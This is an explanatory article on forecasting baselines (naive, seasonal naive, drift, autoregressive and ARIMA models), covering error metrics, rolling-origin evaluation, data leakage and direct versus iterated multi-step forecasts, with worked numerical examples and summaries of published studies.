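# Naive, Autoregressive and ARIMA Baselines in Forecast Comparisons

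## Time series, forecasts and the purpose of a baseline

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as a share's closing price each day or the number of flu patients a hospital admits each week. Forecasting a series means estimating values that nobody has observed yet. Forecasting methods range from one-line rules to neural networks with millions of parameters. Anyone who proposes a new method has to show that it does better than a baseline, which is a simpler, easily reproduced method used for comparison.

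Forecast comparisons often use three baselines. The naive forecast repeats the last observed value. An autoregressive (AR) model predicts the next value from a weighted sum of the last few values. Forecasters often choose how many values to include with AIC, a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. An ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) model can predict changes in the series instead of its levels, and it also uses its own recent errors as predictors. Many forecasters use the KPSS test to decide whether to model the changes. Forecasters often call these methods benchmarks, but "baseline" is safer because machine-learning researchers use "benchmark" for a collection of test data with scoring rules.

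### Forecasts and their errors

A forecaster has observed the values 10, 12, 11, 13, 14, 16, 15 and 17 and wants to predict the next two, which will turn out to be 16 and 18. The forecast origin is the last observation available at the time of the forecast, here 17. The horizon, h, is the number of steps ahead, so the value to predict is 16 at h = 1 and 18 at h = 2. The eight observed values are the training data, which the forecaster may use to choose and fit a method. The next two values, 16 and 18, are held-out data, used only to score the forecasts.

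Scoring a method on its own training data can be very misleading. A seventh-degree polynomial passes through all eight training values, so its training error is zero, but it predicts 138 for the next value, which is actually 16. Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos note in *Evaluating forecast accuracy* that the size of the errors on fitted data is a poor guide to the size of true forecast errors. In *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, Armstrong (2001) also warns against relying on in-sample fit.

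The error of a forecast is the actual value minus the forecast, and the absolute error drops the sign. The mean absolute error (MAE) averages the absolute errors over n forecasts:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |y_i - \hat{y}_i|$$

where $y_i$ is the actual value and $\hat{y}_i$ the forecast. Repeating the last value, 17, for both held-out periods gives errors of −1 and 1. Their plain average is zero, which would suggest a perfect forecast; the MAE is 1. Forecasting the average of the training data, 13.5, gives errors of 2.5 and 4.5 and an MAE of 3.5. MAE is in the units of the series, so comparing it across different series takes some form of scaling.

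Two held-out values from one origin are too few to show which method is better. Svetunkov (2025) notes in *Rolling Origin* that in a fixed-origin evaluation like this one, an outlier or a sudden shift in level can make a poor model look better than a good one. Rolling-origin evaluation reduces the role of luck. After each forecast, the forecaster moves the origin forward, adds the newly available observation to the data and forecasts again, then pools the errors. In the example, the naive forecast from the eighth value is 17 and misses by 1. The origin then moves to the ninth value, 16, which becomes the naive forecast for the tenth period and misses by 2. The one-step MAE over the two origins is 1.5. It differs from the earlier figure of 1 because that figure mixed a one-step forecast with a two-step forecast. In *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir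 (2022) caution against such mixing over long horizons. Short-term dependence may dominate one step ahead but hardly matter 400 steps ahead, where trend and seasonality matter more.

A rolling evaluation is reliable only if each forecast uses just the information available at its origin. This rule is easy to break by accident. For example, smoothing or normalising the whole series before splitting it lets information from the future into the training data. Hewamalage and colleagues call this data leakage and give a subtler example, a "one-day-ahead" model whose inputs include summary statistics for the whole of today. Those statistics aren't complete until midnight, so an office that closes at five could only run the model the next day, by which time its forecast would be a same-day one.

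### Series that return to their mean and series that do not

Which baseline suits a series depends on how the series behaves after a surprise. The plainest case is white noise,

$$y_t = \varepsilon_t$$

where the shocks $\varepsilon_t$ have mean zero, constant variance $\sigma^2$ and no correlation with one another. Yesterday's value carries no information about today's, so the best forecast is the mean. Repeating the last value is a bad idea here, because the forecast then imports yesterday's shock on top of today's, and the average squared error doubles.

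A random walk looks similar on paper:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

In a random walk, each value is the previous one plus an unpredictable step. Since the next step is as likely to go up as down, the best forecast at every horizon is the last value, and the error variance h steps ahead is $h\sigma^2$, which grows without limit. In their textbook chapter *ARIMA models* (OTexts), Hyndman and Athanasopoulos describe long apparent trends and sudden changes of direction as typical of random walks, though both arise by chance.

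White noise is stationary and a random walk is not. A series is stationary when its mean, its variance and the correlation between points a fixed distance apart stay the same over time. In symbols, for every t,

$$E(y_t) = \mu, \qquad \text{Cov}(y_t, y_{t+k}) = \gamma(k)$$

so that the covariance depends only on the gap k. Stationary does not mean flat or featureless. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos count the yearly number of lynx furs traded in Canada as stationary, although it rises and collapses dramatically, because the cycles have no fixed length and nobody can say far ahead when the next peak will come. Google's share price in 2015 was non-stationary, while its daily changes behaved like white noise.

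One equation covers the ground between these cases:

$$y_t = \phi\, y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

With φ = 0 the series is white noise, and with φ = 1 it is a random walk. With φ = 0.5, a shock of 8 shrinks to 4 after one step, then to 2, then to 1, and the series drifts back to its mean. With φ = 1, the whole 8 stays in the series permanently. Forecasters call this permanence of shocks a unit root. The term comes from algebra. For a model with p lags, *ARIMA Models*, a chapter of online course notes, uses the polynomial $1 - \phi_1 z - \dots - \phi_p z^p$. The series has a unit root if this polynomial equals zero at z = 1, which happens exactly when the coefficients add up to one. Differencing removes the unit root by replacing the series with its period-to-period changes. Differencing a random walk leaves only the shocks.

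A stationary series and a random walk need very different forecasts from the same origin. If the example series were stationary around 13.5 with φ = 0.5, the forecasts after 17 would be 15.25, then 14.375, gradually approaching 13.5. If it were a random walk, they would stay at 17.

Neither description quite fits, because the example series climbs. Its changes are 2, −1, 2, 1, 2, −1 and 2, which average 1. It might be a random walk with drift, where each step adds a constant to the shock, or a straight line with stationary noise around it. In the first case a shock shifts all later values, while in the second the series returns to its line. *Stationary Processes*, from the same course notes, recommends differencing in the first case and estimating and subtracting the trend in the second. Eight observations are too few to tell which case applies, and it is also hard to tell with many real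 series.

### What a baseline is for

A forecast's error is hard to interpret without knowing how easy the series was to forecast. In *Persistence Floors*, Surazhsky, Elovici and Brafman (2026) describe their own neural network, which predicted the next state in a simulated navigation task. The network explained 97.94% of the variance of its target, but copying the previous state forward explained 99.62%. The network's squared error was 5.4 times as large as that of copying.

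Their explanation takes two lines. Let V be the variance of a stationary series and ρ the correlation between neighbouring values. The average squared error of copying the last value is $2V(1-\rho)$, so the share of variance that copying explains is

$$1 - \frac{2V(1-\rho)}{V} = 2\rho - 1$$

With ρ = 0.99, which is common when a slow process is sampled often, copying the last value explains 98% of the variance. That score depends only on the data and the sampling rate, so only what a method achieves beyond it counts as skill. Weather forecasters have long scored forecasts by their improvement on persistence, their name for the naive forecast. Surazhsky and colleagues credit this practice to Allan Murphy's papers of 1988 and 1992.

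A baseline can also reveal faults in the evaluation. On a true random walk no method can really beat the last value, and Hewamalage and colleagues point out that any apparent gain there is luck, which a large enough test should expose. Share prices and wind speeds come close to random walks, so a large margin over the naive forecast on such a series is a reason to look for data leakage. Plots are no substitute for this check. A one-step naive forecast plotted against the actual values is the same curve shifted one step to the right, and it looks very accurate because the eye notices the small horizontal gap between the curves, while the error is the vertical gap. The naive forecast is also simple enough that any reader with the data can recompute its score. If the result differs from a published table, someone has used different data, a different split or a different scale.

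A baseline also helps show whether extra complexity is worthwhile. A complicated method needs more data, computing and staff time, and it offers more places to make mistakes. Hyndman (2018), in *A forecast ensemble benchmark*, wrote that he received papers every week whose new methods failed to beat even the simplest alternative, and that he rejected them without review. *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on simple methods, cites a study by Morlidge in which half of the forecasts in a set of businesses were no better than repeating the last value. Manokhin (2026), in *Report the Floor*, argues that gains remain unproven when researchers omit a comparison with a simple method. His own tests also show a limit to this argument, since a last-value forecast that did well one step ahead came last at longer horizons on seasonal data.

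A baseline has to suit the series, because a poorly chosen one is easy to beat. Hewamalage and colleagues criticize papers at leading conferences that compare long-range forecasts of seasonal series with models that have no seasonal component. The usual simple baseline for such series is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the last season.

### Why these three form a ladder

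The naive forecast, the AR model and the ARIMA model allow for progressively more structure, but each step also requires more choices and more parameters to estimate.

| Baseline | Model | What the forecaster chooses or estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Next value = last value | Nothing |
| AR(p) | Constant + weighted sum of the last p values | p, the constant and p weights |
| ARIMA(p,d,q) | The same on the series after d rounds of differencing, plus a weighted sum of the last q errors | p, d and q, any constant, and p + q weights |

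The naive forecast carries the last value over in full, while an AR model can also represent weaker short-term dependence. For a stationary series with known ρ, Surazhsky and colleagues show that the one-lag AR forecast explains a share ρ² of the variance, against 2ρ − 1 for the naive forecast. The difference is (1 − ρ)². At ρ = 0.6, the AR forecast explains 36% of the variance and the naive forecast 20%. At ρ = 0.95, the difference is only a quarter of a percentage point, and the error from estimating ρ on limited data can easily cancel it. This is much of the reason the naive forecast is hard to beat on persistent series. A method that beats the naive forecast but loses to an AR model may have captured only the tendency of the series to return to its mean.

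ARIMA adds differencing and past errors to an autoregressive model. Differencing fixes the carry-over from the last value at one where the data seem to call for it, so the forecaster no longer has to estimate a coefficient close to one. Including past errors reduces the number of parameters needed. In a model with a single past error of weight θ, the current shock is a weighted sum of current and past values, with weights that shrink by a factor of −θ at each step back, so one parameter replaces a long row of AR coefficients.

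Moving from a naive forecast to an AR or ARIMA model does not guarantee better forecasts. The naive forecast is itself an ARIMA(0,1,0) model without a constant, and an AR(p) model is an ARIMA(p,0,0), so a search over ARIMA models can select either one. If the series is short or noisy, the search can also select an order that fits the past by chance and forecasts worse than the simpler models.

### Where the three came from

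The naive forecast has no known inventor. Kyriazi and Thomakos begin their history of baseline methods in the second half of the nineteenth century. Autoregression goes back to 1927, when the British statistician Udny Yule modelled the yearly number of sunspots as a function of the previous two years' numbers plus a random disturbance.

George Box and Gwilym Jenkins set out the ARIMA method in their 1970 book *Time Series Analysis: Forecasting and Control*. They had in mind series with no fixed level in which, in the wording of a later edition hosted by O'Reilly, "one part of the series behaves much like any other part". The analyst first makes the series stationary, usually by differencing, then picks a model, estimates its coefficients, and checks whether the leftover errors look like white noise. If they do not, the analyst tries another model. The final step is to forecast the differenced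 series and add the changes back up. Picking the model originally took skilled judgement and a good deal of time for each series. Software now does it with tests and scores such as KPSS and AIC, so a researcher can run ARIMA as a baseline on thousands of series at once.

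## The naive last-value forecast

The naive forecast uses the value at the forecast origin, $y_T$, at every horizon:

$$\hat{y}_{T+h} = y_T$$

The last-value forecast is also called the persistence, no-change or random-walk forecast. *Model-free quantification of time-series predictability* (2014) instead uses "naive" for the average of all earlier values, so it helps to check the formula behind a results table.

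### Four simple forecasts

The seasonal naive forecast, one of three close variants of the naive forecast, repeats the last full season. If a season lasts m periods, the forecast for each of the next m periods is the value observed m periods earlier, and later forecasts repeat the same cycle. *Predictability Measures for Power Quality Time Series in Medium-Term Forecasting* (2026) explains that for weekly measurements of electrical power quality with a yearly cycle, the forecast for a given week is the value from the same week a year earlier.

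The drift forecast continues the straight line from the first observation to the last:

$$\hat{y}_{T+h} = y_T + h\,\frac{y_T - y_1}{T-1}$$

The historical mean forecast uses the average of all the training values at every horizon. Weather forecasters call it climatology.

The example series goes from 10 to 17 in seven steps, so the drift forecast adds 1 per step. The series has no obvious season, but if its values were quarterly (m = 4), the seasonal naive forecast would repeat the fifth and sixth values.

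| Forecast | h = 1 (actual 16) | h = 2 (actual 18) | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 17 | 17 | 1.0 |
| Drift | 18 | 19 | 1.5 |
| Seasonal naive, m = 4 | 14 | 16 | 2.0 |
| Historical mean | 13.5 | 13.5 | 3.5 |

The naive forecast wins here partly because the series happened to dip in the ninth period.

All four forecasts are easy to produce in software and fairly easy to mix up. According to R Documentation's *Naive and Random Walk Forecasts*, one function in R's forecast package produces both the naive and the drift forecast, with drift off by default. The seasonal version takes m from the frequency stored with the data, so if a daily series is stored with a frequency of 1, the "seasonal" forecast is just the last value.

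### Why the last value is best for a random walk

In a random walk, the value h steps ahead is $y_T + S$, where S is the sum of the next h shocks. Any other forecast can be written as $y_T + c$, where c is its departure from the last value, and its error is S − c. It beats the last-value forecast only if a nonzero c makes the error smaller on average.

For squared error the answer takes one line. The shocks have mean zero, so S does too, and

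$$E(S-c)^2 = \text{Var}(S) + c^2 = h\sigma^2 + c^2$$

which is smallest at c = 0. For absolute error, suppose the shocks are also independent and symmetric, so that a rise of any size is as likely as a fall of the same size. Then S and −S have the same distribution, and $E|S-c|$ equals $E|S+c|$. Averaging the two gives

$$E|S-c| = \tfrac{1}{2}E\big(|S-c| + |S+c|\big) \ge E|S|$$

because S − c and S + c add up to 2S, so their absolute values add up to at least 2|S|. Again no departure from the last value helps, at any horizon. With normal shocks, the expected absolute error is about $0.8\,\sigma\sqrt{h}$, so it doubles when the horizon is four times as long.

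From a single origin, the naive forecast is a flat line, and Hewamalage and colleagues warn that practitioners may mistake this for a fault in the model. The line runs through the middle of the paths the series could take, as a point forecast should, and does not mean that the series itself will stay flat.

The argument requires that the whole of the last value carries over and that the forecaster has no information, from the series or elsewhere, about the direction of the coming shocks. A model with a useful outside input can therefore beat the naive forecast even on a series that looks like a perfect random walk. The shocks don't have to be normally distributed or equally large at all times. Share prices have calm and turbulent spells, and the last value remains the best forecast through both as long as the size of a shock doesn't depend on the direction of earlier ones.

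### Drift, skewed shocks and seasons

Suppose each step adds a constant δ to the shock. The naive forecast then misses by hδ on average. This bias grows in proportion to the horizon, while the random part of the error grows only with the square root of the horizon. The drift forecast removes the bias but must estimate δ from T − 1 past changes, which adds $h^2\sigma^2/(T-1)$ to its average squared error. The naive forecast's bias adds $h^2\delta^2$, so the drift forecast is better on squared error when δ is larger than $\sigma/\sqrt{T-1}$, whatever the horizon. In the example series, the estimated drift is 1 and the estimated threshold is about 0.53, which favours the drift forecast, although the naive forecast did better on the two held-out values.

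When shocks are skewed, the best forecast for squared error can differ from the best forecast for absolute error. For example, if a random walk falls by 1 three times out of four and rises by 3 the rest of the time, its average step is zero, so the last value is the best forecast for squared error. But its MAE one step ahead is 1.5, while a forecast one unit lower has an MAE of 1.0 because it is exactly right three times out of four. The lower forecast has an average squared error of 4, against 3 for the last value. The difference matters less further ahead, because the sum of many independent shocks is nearly symmetric relative to its spread.

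Seasonality can increase the last-value forecast's error far more. *Model-free quantification of time-series predictability* gives the worst case, a square wave that switches level at every step. If the series alternates between 0 and 10, the last-value forecast has no error at h = 2, but at h = 1 it is always off by 10, while the historical mean is off by 5.

Solar forecasters get round this by dividing the measured radiation by what a cloudless sky would give at that hour and carrying the ratio forward, as Voyant, Notton and colleagues (2022) describe in *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting*. If radiation at ten o'clock is 60% of its clear-sky value, the forecast for noon is 60% of the clear-sky value for noon.

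### What the naive forecast costs on a mean-reverting series

The most common failure is milder. Many series return slowly to their mean, and the naive forecast ignores this. For the simplest model of such a series, the AR(1) with coefficient φ, the resulting increase in forecast error has an exact formula.

Let the series have mean μ and variance V. The correlation between values h steps apart is $\phi^h$, and the best forecast moves the last value part of the way back to the mean:

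$$\hat{y}_{T+h} = \phi^h y_T + (1-\phi^h)\mu$$

Voyant and colleagues derive this as a weighted average of persistence and the historical mean, with an error variance of $V(1-\phi^{2h})$. The naive forecast's error is the difference between two values h steps apart, whose variance is $2V(1-\phi^h)$. Since $1-\phi^{2h}$ factors into $(1-\phi^h)(1+\phi^h)$, the ratio of the variances is $2/(1+\phi^h)$. With normal shocks both errors are normal, and the MAE of a normal error centred on zero is always the same multiple of its standard deviation. So

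$$\frac{\text{MAE of naive}}{\text{MAE of best}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\phi^h}}$$

This table gives the excess error of the naive forecast over the best attainable:

| φ | h = 1 | h = 4 | h = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 3% | 10% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 37% | 41% |

In the top row, the best attainable forecast is hardly better than the last value, even before any estimation error. The naive forecast does much worse when φ is negative. At φ = −0.5, its one-step-ahead error is double the best attainable.

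For positive φ the excess never passes about 41%, because the ratio tends to √2 as the horizon grows. At long horizons the last value is almost useless for predicting the future, and the naive forecast's error includes the last value's deviation from the mean as well as the future value's. The historical mean has an error variance of V, so it becomes more accurate than the naive forecast well before then, once $\phi^h$ falls below one half. At φ = 0.9, this happens at the seventh step.

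Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, complained that meteorologists had known about such conditions for more than 30 years and had mostly ignored them when scoring forecasts. A weighted average of climatology and persistence is more accurate than either alone, so using it as the baseline lowers the apparent skill of other forecasts. Murphy expected the scores of many operational weather forecasts to drop as a result.

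Real data roughly follow the formula. Voyant and colleagues tested both forecasts on wind speed, after adjusting for the usual seasonal pattern. At their shortest horizon, the naive forecast had a normalised MAE of 28.6, against 25.4 for the weighted average, a ratio of 1.13. At a horizon ten times longer, the figures were 42.8 and 30.1, a ratio of 1.42, or almost exactly √2. But on temperature at the shortest horizon, the naive forecast had a slightly lower MAE (4.01 against 4.03) and a higher squared error, so a series needn't behave like a textbook AR(1).

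*Benchmarking Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting Models on Neural Activity* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the same divergence in recordings from the mouse cortex, using a loss for whole predicted distributions rather than MAE. After about 1.3 seconds, the AR model's loss levelled off within 5% of the loss from forecasting the average, while the naive forecast's loss kept rising.

### Why good forecasts look like shifted copies

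A model that minimises its error on a persistent series has to forecast close to the last value. Its plot therefore looks almost the same as a plot of the naive forecast, which is the series shifted one step later. For an AR(1) series with φ = 0.95, the best forecast moves the last value only 5% of the way towards the mean. The predictable part accounts for (1 − φ)/2 of the variance of the changes, here 2.5%. The rest of the movement enters the forecast one step late.

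Forecasts that mostly repeat the last value have long misled people. Hurwitz and Marwala (2012), in *Common Mistakes when Applying Computational Intelligence and Machine Learning to Stock Market*, showed a share-price forecast that looked superb over the whole period. A close-up of a few days showed that it did little more than repeat the previous day's price, which is useless for trading because it never predicts a move.

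Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, forecast the next day's close of the S&P 500 share index over 966 trading days with linear regressions and two kinds of recurrent neural network. In their plots the forecasts follow the index closely, but every model had a higher error on average than the naive forecast. The naive forecast's root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) was 53.16 index points, and the best network's was about 54. Correlation barely distinguished the models, at 0.9973 for the naive forecast and at least 0.996 for all the others.

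Kosma, Nikolentzos and colleagues (2022), in *Time Series Forecasting Models Copy the Past*, call a model "mimicking" if its forecasts are closer, in squared error, to the previous values than to the values it was meant to predict. This test is easy to run, but it doesn't separate bad models from good ones. For an AR(1) with positive φ, it flags even the best possible forecast, which has an average squared error of $V(1-\phi^2)$ against the target and a smaller one, $V(1-\phi)^2$, against the previous value.

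Their own results support this. On electricity consumption, one network that counts as mimicking had a squared error 29% below that of the last-value forecast. Adding a penalty for copying made the models better at predicting the direction of change but slightly increased their squared error.

Readers need a comparison that removes the last value. Hewamalage and colleagues suggest a scatter plot of actual values against forecasts, but on an index that climbs for years, even those points will lie close to the diagonal. Plotting forecast changes against actual changes is a stricter test, because the naive forecast then predicts zero every time. The numerical equivalent is to report the naive error beside the model's. This matters even more for networks that start from the last value and learn only a correction to it, as the trained models do in *Evaluating the Generalizability of Foundation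 Models for Extreme Environmental Events* (2026), a study of wildfire smoke.

### The wrong variant is an easy target

A paper can make its method look better than it is by using the last value as the naive baseline on seasonal data. *IND-Eval* (Haugland, Gulin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 187 forecasting tasks from nine industrial sources, including oil wells, a metro train and solar plants, makes it possible to measure this effect. Its main score divides a method's scaled absolute error by that of the seasonal naive forecast, so the seasonal naive forecast scores 1.000. The last-value forecast scores 1.217 overall.

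| Source | Last value | Seasonal naive |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity (370 meters) | 2.05 | 1.00 |
| Solar (137 simulated plants) | 1.74 | 1.00 |
| ETT (electricity transformers) | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| Mesa del Sol (microgrid) | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| The other five sources | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All nine | 1.217 | 1.000 |

The overall figure understates the problem because the last-value and seasonal naive forecasts are identical on five of the sources. The benchmark's rules allow a season only where a physical or calendar cycle applies across the task, fits in the history available to the model and shows up in the data. Those five sources fail that test, so their season length is 1. Over the four sources where the two baselines differ, the last value's error is about 55% higher. On the electricity data, a method that only matched the seasonal naive forecast could report an error 51% below "the naive baseline".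 Using the last value as the baseline also inflates the results of good methods. TimesFM-3, a Google network trained in advance on many series, has an overall error 29% below the seasonal naive forecast and 41% below the last value.

The seasonal naive forecast can also be the weaker baseline. On a random walk with no season, it uses a value that is m steps old when a more recent one is available. For a daily share price with a five-day trading week, its one-step MAE is √5, or about 2.2, times that of the last-value forecast.

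Murphy's rule was to use the most accurate naive method as the standard of reference, and Voyant and colleagues likewise advise trying all the simple methods. The forecaster should choose the method by rolling-origin evaluation on the training data, because choosing it on the held-out values would give the baseline an unfair advantage.

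## Autoregressive forecasts

An autoregressive model estimates from the data how much of the last value to carry forward, and it can use earlier values as well. The AR model of order p, written AR(p), is

$$y_t = c + \phi_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p y_{t-p} + \varepsilon_t$$

where c is a constant, the φs are weights and $\varepsilon_t$ is an unpredictable shock. If the series is stationary, its mean is

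$$\mu = \frac{c}{1-\phi_1-\dots-\phi_p}$$

An autoregressive baseline needs a constant term. Without one, its long-range forecasts approach zero instead of the series mean, which makes it easy to beat on any series whose mean isn't close to zero.

### Estimating the weights

Least squares chooses the constant and weights that make the sum of squared one-step errors as small as possible. It is an ordinary regression of each value on the p values before it, so a series of T values supplies T − p rows of data. With p = 1, the example series gives seven rows, pairing 10 with 12, 12 with 11 and so on. The earlier values in these pairs average 13 and the later ones 14. The products of their deviations add up to 22, and the squared deviations of the earlier values add up to 28, so

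$$\hat\phi = \frac{22}{28} \approx 0.786, \qquad \hat c = 14 - 0.786 \times 13 \approx 3.79$$

The forecast for the ninth value is 3.79 + 0.786 × 17, or 17.14.

The Yule-Walker method starts from the covariances of a stationary series. Write the model in deviations from the mean, multiply both sides by the deviation k steps earlier and take averages. The shock drops out because it has no correlation with the past, which leaves

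$$\gamma(k) = \phi_1\gamma(k-1) + \dots + \phi_p\gamma(k-p), \qquad k = 1,\dots,p$$

The forecaster solves these p equations for the p unknown weights, using the covariances measured on the training data. For p = 1, the weight is the correlation between neighbouring values, which is 20.25/42, or 0.482, in the example. The training mean is 13.5, so the forecast is 13.5 + 0.482 × 3.5, or 15.19.

Yule-Walker and least squares give nearly the same answer on a long stationary series, but here their forecasts differ by almost two units because the series climbs. Yule-Walker measures every deviation from a single mean and always produces a stationary model, so its forecasts return to the average of the training data. Least squares doesn't force the forecasts back to that average, but it can produce a weight above one, which makes the forecasts diverge. R's built-in `ar` function, which chooses the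 order by AIC, uses Yule-Walker by default. Anyone reproducing an AR baseline therefore needs to know the estimation method as well as the order.

### Forecasting several steps ahead

Beyond the next value, an AR model needs inputs that nobody has observed yet. The simplest solution is to use the model's own forecasts in their place. Take an AR(2) with c = 2.7, φ₁ = 0.5 and φ₂ = 0.3, whose mean is 2.7/0.2 = 13.5. The example series ends with 15 and 17, so the next two forecasts are

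$$\hat y_9 = 2.7 + 0.5 \times 17 + 0.3 \times 15 = 15.7$$

$$\hat y_{10} = 2.7 + 0.5 \times 15.7 + 0.3 \times 17 = 15.65$$

The next two forecasts are 15.24 and 15.01. The forecast falls to 14.08 by the tenth step and 13.62 by the twentieth, so the last observations have almost no influence and the forecast is nearly the mean.

Forecasters call this the iterated (or recursive) method. Substituting the first line into the second gives the two-step forecast in terms of observed values only:

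$$\hat y_{10} = 4.05 + 0.55 \times 17 + 0.15 \times 15$$

Iterating an AR(2) model two steps ahead gives a weight of φ₁² + φ₂ = 0.55 on the latest value and φ₁φ₂ = 0.15 on the one before it. The direct method estimates these two weights without a one-step model, by regressing each value on the values two and three steps earlier. It needs a separate regression for every horizon. According to *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* (2020), direct forecasting is standard practice in machine learning, while AR baselines are usually iterated.

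If the one-step model has the right lags, iterating it is more accurate than a direct regression at horizon h. The direct regression loses h − 1 rows, and the errors in neighbouring rows share most of the same shocks, so each row adds less new information. On a long AR(1) series with φ = 0.9, the direct estimate of the 12-step weight has about two and a half times the sampling variance of the iterated one. But if the one-step model is wrong, iterating it repeats the mistake at every step, which the direct regression avoids by fitting horizon h itself.

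The example series shows the bias. With one lag, the iterated two-step weight is 0.786², or 0.617, and the forecast for the tenth value is 17.26. The direct regression has only six rows and gives a weight of 0.886 and a forecast of 18.17. The actual value was 18, so the direct forecast was closer. A single forecast is weak evidence, but the gap between the weights is a sign that the series isn't an AR(1).

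Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, argue that linear iterated forecasts have no such disadvantage. They prove that for any pair of weights a two-step forecast puts on two lags, some one-step model produces exactly those weights when iterated. But a forecaster who fits the model to one-step errors won't necessarily find it. In the example, a one-step weight of 0.94 would reproduce the direct forecast's weight, but least squares gave 0.79.

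The usual account can fail altogether for nonlinear models. Iterating a nonlinear model produces functions that a direct model of the same form can't represent, so the iterated forecast can have less bias and more variance. Green and colleagues found this pattern when they used a very small neural network to forecast electricity transformer data two steps ahead. Over 50 random starts, the iterated network had lower error on average than the direct one but varied more.

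### Testing both methods on 170 economic series

Theorists have tended to prefer direct forecasts because a short autoregression is unlikely to be exactly right. Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, compared direct and iterated forecasts for 170 monthly US series covering 1959 to 2002. The series measured output and sales, employment, construction and orders, interest rates and asset prices, and prices, wages and money totals (35 series).

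They took logarithms of quantities and prices, differenced the series that appeared to have unit roots, and fitted the AR models to the result. They converted the forecasts back to the original level or its logarithm before scoring them. They forecast 3, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead, with the lag order fixed at 4, fixed at 12, or chosen between 0 and 12 by AIC or by BIC, which penalises extra lags more heavily. For most series the first forecast origin was January 1979, and the origin moved forward one month at a time. At each origin they re-estimated every model on all the data up to that month and chose the AIC and BIC lag orders again.

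The table gives the average ratio of the direct forecast's mean squared error to the iterated forecast's. A ratio above 1 favours iterating.

| Lag order | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 12 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| BIC | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| AIC | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.09 |

The average differences are small up to a year ahead, but at two years the direct forecasts are 5 to 10% worse. The measure is squared error, so a ratio of 1.09 corresponds to only about a 4% difference in MAE if the two methods' errors have a similar distribution. The differences vary much more across individual series. At 24 months with AIC, the ratio was 0.91 or lower for a tenth of the series and 1.29 or higher for another tenth.

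Direct forecasts were slightly more accurate at short horizons when the model had few lags. To test whether this was luck, Marcellino and colleagues simulated 200 data sets in which the iterated model was correct. With four lags or lags chosen by BIC, average ratios as low as those observed at three and six months occurred in fewer than 0.5% of the simulations. So the gain was probably real, though it was at most 3%.

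Nearly all of the advantage of direct forecasts came from prices, wages and money. For those 35 series, direct forecasts with BIC had a squared error 14% lower on average than iterated forecasts at 6 and 12 months. With 12 lags the advantage vanished, and the ratios of squared errors were 1.01 and 1.00. ARIMA models fitted to eight of the wage and price series put a large weight on the past error, between 0.50 and 0.94, and an autoregression needs many lags to imitate such a model. Four lags are too few, and iterating the short model compounds the error. Twelve lags largely remove the problem, so the iterated forecasts failed because they used too few lags.

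They also ranked all eight combinations of method and lag order on each series. An iterated forecast was the most accurate for 70% of series at 3 months, 75% at 6, 79% at 12 and 81% at 24. On average over all 170 series, no method had a lower squared error than iterated AIC at any horizon. Its error relative to the iterated four-lag model averaged 0.99, 0.97, 0.97 and 1.00 at the four horizons. Iterated AIC used long lags for prices and short ones for most other series, but the 12-lag model was clearly better for prices and the four-lag model was slightly better for the other series.

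All eight competitors were autoregressions, so the study shows how to build an AR baseline but not whether that baseline beats the naive forecast. It also does not show how to choose the amount of differencing, which the researchers decided by judgement before fitting. Differencing prices, wages and money twice left the general pattern unchanged.

The same researchers repeated the exercise with models that forecast two series jointly, using 2,000 random pairs. These models have more coefficients to estimate, and direct forecasting reduced accuracy by more. At 24 months with AIC, the average ratio rose from 1.09 to 1.15.

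### Later work on the same data

Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2010), in *Variable Selection, Estimation and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems*, used the same 170 series but estimated each model on a fixed number of recent months, which let them vary the amount of data. With 120 months and AIC, the direct forecasts' squared error was 1.5% higher than the iterated forecasts' at a horizon of 3 months, 8% higher at 12 and 21% higher at 24. With 240 months, the difference was close to zero at 3 and 6 months and about 9% at 24.

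The share of series on which direct forecasting won changed in the same way:

| Estimation window | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 months | 44% | 43% | 22% | 18% |
| 240 months | 52% | 51% | 36% | 24% |

The variance argument predicts this, since an inefficient estimator loses less accuracy when it has more data. In one of Pesaran and colleagues' simulations, 24-step-ahead direct AR forecasts with AIC had a squared error 21% higher than iterated ones when the models had 60 observations, and less than 1% higher when they had 240. They concluded that direct forecasts are more accurate only when the one-step model is badly wrong. They also improved some direct forecasts by adjusting AIC for the overlapping errors, which the standard formula ignores.

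*Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) cites the 2006 result as a reason for using iterated forecasts from its econometric baselines, which it compares with pretrained neural networks. When it does fit direct regressions, it uses only days whose h-step target is already known at the forecast origin. For a 20-day horizon, this excludes the last 20 days as starting points because their targets fall after the origin. Including them is an easy mistake to make, and it would leak future data into the baseline and give it an unfair advantage.

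### How much data an AR model needs

Whether a fitted AR model beats the naive forecast depends on how much estimation error its weights contain. Suppose a regression has k coefficients, counting the constant, and N rows of data. Far from a unit root, its expected squared error one step ahead is approximately

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{k}{N}\right)$$

where σ² is the variance of the shocks. Each coefficient adds about σ²/N, whether or not the true model needs it.

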